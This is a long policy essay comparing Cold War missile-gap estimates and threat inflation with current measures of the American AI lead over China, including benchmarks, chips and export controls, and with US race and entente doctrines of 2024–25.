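By then Americans were worrying about missiles. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The forecast of up to 500 launchers followed in December.

The agencies disagreed widely. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had forecast the year before that the Soviets would have 50 missiles ready to launch in mid-1961, while the CIA had forecast 150 and the Air Force 200. When the Soviets stopped testing the missile for a long period in 1958–59, the CIA, Army and Navy thought the engineers had run into trouble, but the Air Force thought the Soviets had finished testing and were already deploying it.

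Analysts also changed how they measured Soviet missile strength. *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), an internal CIA history, says White House and congressional concern led the agency to schedule three major estimates for late 1959. In these estimates, analysts for the first time gave more weight to launchers than to missiles, because a missile without a launcher is of little use in a war.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Soon after he took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House denied the story. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast.

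In June 1961 analysts still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 intercontinental launchers, but that September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate, which describes the change as a "sharp downward revision" based on new information. Censors removed most references to where that information came from, but Garthoff identifies satellite photographs as the most important source. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50. The Soviets had actually deployed only four of the cumbersome first model because they had decided to wait for a better missile.

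In October the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. This lead was as secure as any, but the build-up continued. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 intercontinental launchers in 1963–65, while the United States added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers between 1963 and 1967. The head of Strategic Air Command wanted an even larger force, with some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times as many as the country built, according to the popular history writer Gresham. McNamara admitted in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal.

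There was another reason for these weapons besides the gap. Missiles in submarines and underground silos were harder to destroy than bombers on runways, so they made both a surprise attack and a hasty response less likely. That is a reason to replace vulnerable weapons, but it doesn't explain why the total had to be so high.

### When the forecasts were too low

Americans exaggerated Soviet strength in the two gaps, but they underestimated it at other times. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear strategist, compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers with what the Soviets actually deployed. He took the predictions from the defense secretary's annual reports for 1962 to 1972, because secretaries used these reports to justify their programmes to Congress. He found that the predictions were systematically too low. In February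 1962, for example, McNamara predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 intercontinental launchers by mid-1967, and they had nearly 700.

Wohlstetter accepted that the missile gap was a mistake but thought people had made too much of it. Analysts had predicted too many intercontinental missiles but too few of the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. Later official histories support him on the 1960s. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. They had assumed that Moscow, unlike Washington, would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack.

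He also disputed the idea that exaggerating a threat must speed up an arms race, since responding may seem pointless if the threat looks big enough. McNamara had used this argument against building a large missile defence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) goes further, arguing that the United States has never been the main cause of an action-reaction arms race.

Wohlstetter's evidence rules out a constant upward bias, but his sample begins after both gaps had closed. It also covers numbers of missiles and bombers, which mattered less once one missile could carry several warheads. The low forecasts didn't make Americans feel secure for long. Garthoff thinks they increased the alarm of the 1970s, because the Soviet force kept growing past the levels at which analysts had expected it to stop. A leader that overestimates its rival thinks its lead is too small, but it may also decide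 that it needs a bigger margin after the shock of learning that it had underestimated the rival.

### Team B

The low forecasts gave critics of the CIA a reasonable case for an outside review. The president's intelligence advisory board proposed one in 1975, but the CIA's director, William Colby, refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, when President Gerald Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) recounts. The main panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It examined the same secret evidence as the official analysts and concluded that the Soviets might expect to achieve, within ten years, enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

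The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* found the review legitimate and some of its criticisms valid, but found that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. The committee didn't judge whose estimates were right. Garthoff, writing after the Soviet collapse, thinks nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B overestimated the range and number of Backfire bombers and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. It described a relentless build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. It was even worried by the lack of evidence that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines.

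Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and argues that some analytical faults of that period, such as looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation, continue to distort American assessments of adversaries. This criticism of method may be fair, but avoiding those faults did not make Team B's own predictions any better.

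The official analysts weren't much more accurate in these years. From 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high. After successful Soviet missile tests, they concluded that America's Minuteman missiles would be vulnerable to a surprise attack by 1980–81. Politicians called this the "window of vulnerability". By the mid-1980s the analysts had moved the date to the early 1990s. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that even if the Soviet Union had been able to threaten these missiles, it probably couldn't have gained anything politically, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the rest of the American force so formidable.

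### From superiority to sufficiency and back

As the estimates changed, so did the position presidents thought they needed. Until the late 1960s, the usual public standard was superiority. Richard Nixon promised in his 1968 campaign to restore it. A week after taking office in January 1969, he said he preferred "sufficiency" to either superiority or parity.

After the campaign, Nixon adopted a different standard, sufficiency, partly because regaining the old lead would have been very expensive. The evidence had changed little since the campaign, though it had changed over several years, and in 1969 the Soviet Union passed the United States in intercontinental missile launchers. His administration defined sufficiency mainly as being able to retaliate after a surprise attack and giving the Soviets no reason to strike first in a crisis. Both sides could meet those requirements at once. But the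 definition also required that the Soviets not be able to do much more damage than they would suffer, so a Soviet build-up could still make American forces insufficient. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, reportedly said that sufficiency was a good word for speeches and meant nothing more.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger adopted "essential equivalence", which required American forces to match Soviet ones overall in features such as numbers, accuracy and the weight that missiles could carry. Allies and rivals also had to see the two forces as equal. The change was partly a response to new evidence, since in 1973 the Soviets had tested missiles with multiple warheads and had overtaken the United States in the combined number of missile launchers and bombers. But the new standard was also more demanding, because a country able to retaliate could still fail it by seeming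 weaker. The United States was pulling further ahead in the number of warheads, which the new standard might have treated as decisive.

The Republican platform of 1980 called for the United States to regain military superiority. By then the Soviets were adding about 1,000 warheads a year and had invaded Afghanistan, which was real evidence of a more dangerous rival, but some of the evidence about missile accuracy and military spending was mistaken. The United States still had superiority in strategic warheads, with 9,200 to the Soviet Union's 6,000, but supporters of a build-up emphasised that the Soviets had more launchers and larger missiles.

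A lower estimate of Soviet military spending did not lead the Reagan administration to reconsider how much the United States needed. The CIA had believed that Soviet spending was growing by 4–5% a year, but in 1982 its analysts worked out that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2%, with almost none in weapons procurement. Garthoff says the administration stopped mentioning the subject.

### Telling inflation from honest error

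Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They also set out the realist objection that governments can't know a rival's intentions and have good reason to prepare for the worst. A forecast that proves far too high may have been reasonable when analysts made it.

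Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq, offers four ways to tell inflation from ordinary caution:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- The same people choose the worst case on several questions that have little to do with each other.
- They accept alarming intelligence on weaker evidence than they would require of reassuring intelligence.
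- They argue in a circle, for example by inferring weapons from hostile intentions and hostile intentions from the weapons.

By Kaufmann's tests, the early bomber forecasts were mostly honest errors. Analysts had little evidence, said so, and eventually corrected themselves. Team B comes much closer to threat inflation. It chose the alarming answer on bombers, missiles, civil defence and the Soviet economy, and treated missing evidence as a warning. But its members probably believed what they wrote. Because a biased estimate can be sincere, the tests are more useful for judging an argument than for establishing a motive.

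### Why the measure drifts

Worst-case planning was the most defensible source of error. Analysts believed that an underestimate could result in defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to build more weapons than it needed. According to Garthoff, they hardly ever considered that American weapons might cause the Soviets to build more, in which case the extra weapons would increase the danger.

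Bureaucratic interests also often favoured high estimates. The Air Force, which would receive the new bombers and land-based missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of the Soviet ones. A Cato Institute study explains that such interests dominate debate because military services and manufacturers gain a lot from a larger programme, while each taxpayer loses too little to organise against it. But an interested party can still give the most accurate estimate. In 1964 the Air Force forecast 600 to 900 Soviet intercontinental launchers by 1970, which was much too low but closer than anyone else's forecast.

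Secrecy made errors harder to correct. Eisenhower wouldn't reveal the U-2 flights, so he couldn't show his critics the photographs. In 1969 the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, objected through an aide to a draft passage saying the Soviets couldn't hope to attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director removed the passage, and the State Department's analysts put it back as a dissent. Soviet secrecy did at least as much harm, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged Americans to believe he had far more missiles than he did. A follower that exaggerates its strength may therefore delay the restraint it wants from the leader.

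Underestimating a rival is also politically riskier than overestimating it. A president who underestimates a rival may lose an election or a war, but few voters punish a president for building missiles that turned out to be unnecessary. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long tradition in both American parties of winning support through fear, and uses policy towards China as one of two examples.

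### A threshold that nobody reaches

A government can sincerely follow the lead condition, without changing the rule or lying about the evidence, and still never slow down. Suppose it requires a catch-up time of 12 months, and its analysts' best estimate is about 14, with a range of 8 to 20. A planner who trusts the best estimate can slow down now. One who plans for the worst case assumes 8 months and keeps going until the best estimate reaches 18. If the rival becomes more secretive as it falls behind, and the uncertainty grows to 9 months either way, the best estimate has to reach 21.

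The standard for a secure lead moves more easily when strength can be measured in several ways. In 1980 the United States led the Soviet Union in warheads but trailed in launchers. A government that insists on leading by every measure will nearly always find one on which it is behind. An AI lead can be measured in at least as many ways, including benchmark scores, chips and months of lag. A leader could limit the problem by publishing its measure and threshold in advance.

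Slowing when a rival slows also depends on estimates. If an American president had promised in 1976 to slow down when the Soviets did, the CIA would have taken six years to notice that Soviet military spending had slowed. But two states that match each other's restraint can agree on what to count. After SALT I capped missile launchers, American analysts had little reason to argue about how many the Soviets had. They kept arguing about missile accuracy, spending and intentions, which the agreement didn't cover.

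## Measuring the American lead in AI and the standard it must meet

American companies have built every leading general-purpose AI model since 2023, but estimates of their lead over Chinese companies in 2026 range from 3% on one measure to about 13 months on another. Since 2021, American officials and companies have set several standards for how large that lead should be, and the most influential one doesn't specify a number.

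### Months behind on benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026; its earlier comparison found three months. This lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but American companies publish some too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

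That four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI has also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The same gap can therefore equal four months, seven months or more than eight, depending on how it is converted into time.

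The results differ because companies release models in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure the gap. Counting from the frontier model just above the follower's score makes the gap look too short, while counting from the one just below makes it look too long. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a trend line to each side and compare the lines.

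The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5, which scored 150.0, was more than eight months old. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, which put Kimi between six and seven months behind on the trend. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which is equivalent to about five months of progress.

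The gap on a particular skill can differ from the gap on an overall index. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that, under a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That finding is a reason to worry about who catches up, but it doesn't measure how soon they will.

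### Kimi K3 and the percentages

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open model, and some people took it as evidence that the American lead was disappearing. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) described American AI policy as at a crucial crossroads. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence had calculated a performance gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said Kimi showed that the success of Zhipu, another Chinese company, "was not a one-off". By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

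One model can be better than another even when the percentage gap between their scores is small. Suppose an American model answers 97% of a test's questions correctly and a Chinese one answers 94%. The scores differ by about 3%, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. As both models approach a perfect score, the gap has to shrink, even if the leader is still as many months ahead.

Other measures still showed an American lead after K3. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* essay, reported that Epoch put K3 and other leading Chinese models a few months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Epoch then placed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis,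 the leading American model scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 28%. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had reported a gap of 3%.

Something similar had happened in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that almost two years later, Chinese models were still about six months behind.

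### Chips and adoption

The American lead is largest in computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, which should provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. According to ChinaTalk, leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

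The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk draws on, estimates that this sixteenfold chip advantage should be worth about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. That leaves six or seven months, close to Epoch's average, so the chip and benchmark figures may be compatible. But evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, and the conversion from chips to months is imprecise. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make a sixteenfold one worth 14 to 29 months.

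Adoption can't be measured in months. Anthropic fears that China could put slightly weaker models to use faster and gain more from them. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding replies that China is usually slow to spread new technology, and that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. China's government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it isn't clear what it will count. These targets also don't show what China has achieved so far.

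### Models that outsiders can't test

Epoch can compare only the models that companies release. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Chinese analysts could read about it but had no ordinary way to test it.

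Americans may soon have the same problem, because Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed, according to Anthropic. Each government would then know roughly how good its own country's hidden models were but have to guess about the other's. Officials in Beijing could reasonably fear that American companies were holding back much better models, while officials in Washington could fear that a Chinese company was about to match the American ones.

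### From two generations to the largest possible lead

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. This was a relative standard, since China could keep improving its chips as long as America did too.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying only "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The following month the administration imposed broad controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the speech as setting the stage for two years of further restrictions.

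Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before becoming Anthropic's head of national security. In December 2025, he stated the same aim to the Senate in almost the same words, but extended it from AI to the sciences and industries that AI could transform (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic's May 2026 paper was more specific, saying that tighter controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

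The table compares the available measures with the standards that contain a number. A dash means that the two can't be compared.

| Measure | Estimated American lead | Two chip generations | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, American and Chinese models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average | – | No | No |
| Epoch, closed and open models, 2026 | 4 months | – | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4–7 months | – | No | No |
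| Ahmed, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | – | No | No |
| Computing power, without distillation | About 13 months | – | Barely | No |
| Chip manufacturing | Two to three generations | Yes | – | – |
| Percentage gaps and adoption | No figure in months | – | – | – |

America's lead in the chip row depends partly on its allies. China struggles to make 7-nanometre chips in large numbers, while TSMC in Taiwan makes 2-nanometre chips, which are three generations ahead. America and its allies are already far enough ahead to meet the 2021 standard, but only the estimate that ignores distillation reaches even the lower figure in Anthropic's standard.

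The United States could never meet a standard of "as large as possible" with months to spare. Suppose it were 30 months ahead and needed a lead of only 24. It could spend the other six months on safety. But if it needed the largest possible lead, it couldn't spend any, because any slowdown would leave it with a smaller lead than it could have had. The same would be true if it were 60 months ahead.

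Sullivan and Chhabra were explaining export policy and didn't promise to slow down at any point. The difficulty arises when restraint depends on the lead. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed, and that this lead should be "as large as possible" to give them breathing room. The first statement would allow some slowing now, while the second gives a reason to put it off. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

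In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, America leads by 12 to 24 months and is still extending its lead, so the company doesn't treat a lead of that length as a point at which it would slow down. It says a large lead would make talks with China about AI safety more productive, but it doesn't say what America would offer in those talks.

### How export controls are meant to lengthen the lead

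With fewer advanced chips, Chinese companies have to train smaller models and run fewer experiments. They can also serve fewer customers, which leaves them less money for the next model. Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor America could control.

Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress forecast of how much new computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed exports of a more powerful chip, America would add only about twice as much. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so the three cases would give leads of about 16, 11 and three months before any distillation, provided the ratios lasted. Even if these estimates are right, they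 measure how many months China would be behind and don't show how long America could stop.

American controls still have large gaps. They cover the sale of advanced chips but not their rental, so ByteDance can use Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and other Chinese companies rent them in Malaysia and Singapore. Enforcement has sometimes worked. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But Washington has also loosened the rules, approving sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January 2026, although Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it.

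Stopping distillation could add more months than tightening chip controls. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasted, and distillation is worth half the chip advantage, the American lead could grow towards 13 months without American companies speeding up. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round the new safeguards. They can still copy code and the actions a model takes, which the companies can't hide as easily.

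Controls also have drawbacks that don't show up when the lead is measured in months. China retaliated with restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, particularly if governments later wanted to use chips to verify an agreement.

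Some people argue for a modest lead instead, because a very large one could prompt China to make chip independence its first priority. Astral Codex Ten finds this too clever, and replies that anyone who believes it can't also object that safety rules would shrink the lead. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that China would respond to a 24-month lead as calmly as it has to a seven-month one.

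### The charge of threat inflation

Anthropic and its critics mostly accept that Chinese models are months behind American ones, but they disagree about what China is trying to do and how much a few months matter.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies have exaggerated the contest to win contracts, funding and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. China's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention AGI and is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing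 power.

Chinese companies may have larger ambitions than the plan does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should face up to its gap in AI and "firmly seize the initiative", as Chhabra reminded senators. So it is fair to describe China as a serious competitor close behind. Altman's claim looks much more like exaggeration, because it went well beyond the evidence and came with a request for money.

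Qian describes a subtler form of this, in which Americans switch to a new measure of the threat whenever the old one looks reassuring, much as they settled on Soviet launchers in 1980. Chinese models stay months behind on benchmarks, so Americans worry instead about China's talent, data and electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn that electricity into AI.

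Ding's main objection is that a lead in models takes a long time to become a lead in power. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that each took decades to spread. Electrification changed armed forces slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to deploy a new military capability within weeks.

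Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, but the passage he quotes from Armstrong and colleagues is about the number of teams in a race. In their model, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, which supports Anthropic's position.

### Companies with something to gain

There are commercial interests on both sides of this debate. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it has lost that market because of export controls. He has also claimed that China is only "nanoseconds" behind, which makes the controls look futile. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has lobbied against stronger controls. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that "every month counts" because America was only six to nine months ahead, but he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. He argued that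 it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. The *New York Times* found that he had stakes in 449 companies related to AI while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved this.

Anthropic gains from strict controls because they hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and it gains from action against distillation because that protects its products. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so American AI companies also benefit when Nvidia's chips stay in the United States. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the race as an argument against a Californian AI safety bill. Aschenbrenner, whose essay called for a huge American build-out to beat China, started a fund that invests in chips, energy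 and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion.

The critics also have some stake in this dispute. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and also funded research groups that helped shape export controls. These interests don't make any claim false, but they are a reason to give more weight to Epoch's scores than to a chief executive's description of them.

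### Whether a small lead could be decisive

Anthropic's best answer to the charge of exaggeration is that AI may soon do much of the research on its successors. If a good enough model made research ten times as fast, a country six months ahead could make five years' worth of progress at today's pace before its rival had such a model. Past technologies that spread slowly would then be a poor guide, because none of them improved itself. Anthropic also cites Mythos Preview as an early sign of the speed-up. It helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

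Arbel and Tokson think such a lead would probably be brief. Returns to research usually diminish, and chips and electricity would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The rival would also speed up once its own models were good enough. Their main example of how a lead is lost is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 within four months. Ding adds that when OpenAI had AI write all the code for a product as an experiment, engineers at one stage spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes.

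These objections make a permanent advantage less likely, but they don't rule out a dangerous temporary one. In the tenfold example, a leader six months ahead would lose its advantage if it stopped for long. With a 24-month lead, it could pause for a year and still make ten years' worth of today's progress before its rival reached the same point. That is the strongest reason for wanting Anthropic's longer lead before slowing down, although such a lead would also give Beijing a motive for preventive action.

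## Entente and win-the-race doctrines in United States AI strategy, 2024–2025

From June 2024 to July 2025, American writers and officials published arguments that the United States had to lead in AI. Two of the best known, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, gave the same example of a two-year lead with six months of it spent on safety. The main official documents contain no such figures, and by July 2025 the White House was treating victory as the goal. One can compare these positions by what each author wanted the lead for, how large it had to be, and when the leader would slow down.

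### A two-year lead and a six-month delay

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected companies to build AGI as soon as 2027, and AI systems to then take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. Kannegieter (2024) thought the assumptions behind the 2027 forecast needed more scrutiny. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argued that developers might have to delay by about six months during this "intelligence explosion", or move much of their computing power to safety research. If the United States were only two months ahead, he thought it would almost certainly race on with no margin for safety. With a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, it could "cash in" part of that lead.

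This statement of the lead condition is almost complete, since it gives a purpose, the size of the lead and how much of it to use. But Aschenbrenner didn't say what evidence would start the delay, who would decide, or whether the two years were a calendar lag or a catch-up time. If he meant catch-up time, the United States would have 18 months of its lead left after the delay.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for military reasons, arguing that superintelligence would bring such a large advantage in war that "the United States must win". He mentioned safety at the start of the chapter, but argued the military case in detail before returning to the extra time a lead would give. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, which he attributed to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence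 could be just as decisive, and might even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI improved fast enough, even a few months might be decisive. A president who believed this would find it very hard to give up six months of lead.

Aschenbrenner also wanted to offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He hoped this would head off a last-ditch Chinese attempt at sabotage. Yet the offer would come after much of the danger it was meant to prevent because, as he warned in a footnote, states would have a big incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters *before* anyone pulled irreversibly ahead.

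### The entente strategy

In October 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

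In this plan, only the adversary stops. Amodei did not specify how large the advantage should be or when the democracies would slow down, so the passage on its own offers only a plan for winning. The omission is less surprising in context, because the essay is mostly about what could go right with AI.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use the term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority", which he combined with an economic offer, while Aschenbrenner wrote of complete dominance. Their terms for the loser also differed. Aschenbrenner would leave China's government alone. Amodei wanted democracies to "win the information war" by giving people in repressive countries AI tools that their governments couldn't block, and he hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. A Chinese leader who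 accepted Amodei's bargain would be giving up the race and accepting a threat to the Communist Party's rule, so the promised benefits would have to be very large.

In January 2025 Amodei made a narrower argument, again about winning. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the incoming administration to establish "a historic advantage". Later that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described two possible worlds in 2026–27. If China could get millions of advanced chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Amodei wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance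 and that everyone should share in the scientific and medical benefits, but he didn't mention slowing down.

Within about two weeks Amodei gave a different reason for the same export controls. In a ChinaTalk interview published on 5 February, he said that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. But if America were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months" of that lead on making its systems safe. He thought the United States would have to speed up to some extent, which would leave it less time to be careful. Export controls would widen the gap without using up that time. He admitted that the approach might be futile.

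### Official plans under Biden

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* appeared the same month as Amodei's essay. Biden directed agencies to "preserve and expand" American advantages in AI and warned that competitors might soon spend more than American developers could match. But his first objective was to lead the world in developing safe AI, and he wrote that the country should measure its success by its influence on global norms as well as its technology.

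The public text does not specify how large the lead should be or when to slow down. A classified annex deals partly with adversaries' use of AI. The government would test new models for dangerous capabilities only if companies volunteered them. Biden presented this testing as essential to preserving America's lead, so in his account safety and speed hardly conflicted.

Biden's memorandum left some room for negotiated restraint. It gave officials 120 days to write a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on how to engage competitors. That deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office.

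The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted something much closer to a pure race. The first recommendation in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, published that November, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the commission called the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. On that view, the United States had no general lead that would let it slow down for safety, and the commission proposed to gain one by going faster. The United States kept making atomic bombs throughout the four-year monopoly it gained from the original Manhattan Project.

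### Winning as the aim

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed another order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote prosperity, security and human flourishing. He also told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, including the October memorandum.

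Vice President Vance stated the change of emphasis openly at a summit in Paris on 11 February, six days after Amodei's interview appeared. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Amodei wanted a lead so that America had room to regulate its companies, while Vance saw heavy regulation as one way America could lose its lead.

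In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which compares AI to the space race and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes Trump's declaration that "America is going to win it". The plan recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks. However, it doesn't suggest that America might ever trade speed for safety.

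The comparison with the space race is a little misleading because that race had a finish. Landing on the Moon in 1969 allowed the United States to cut its programme, which it did. A country that has to maintain dominance never reaches a point where it has won and can relax.

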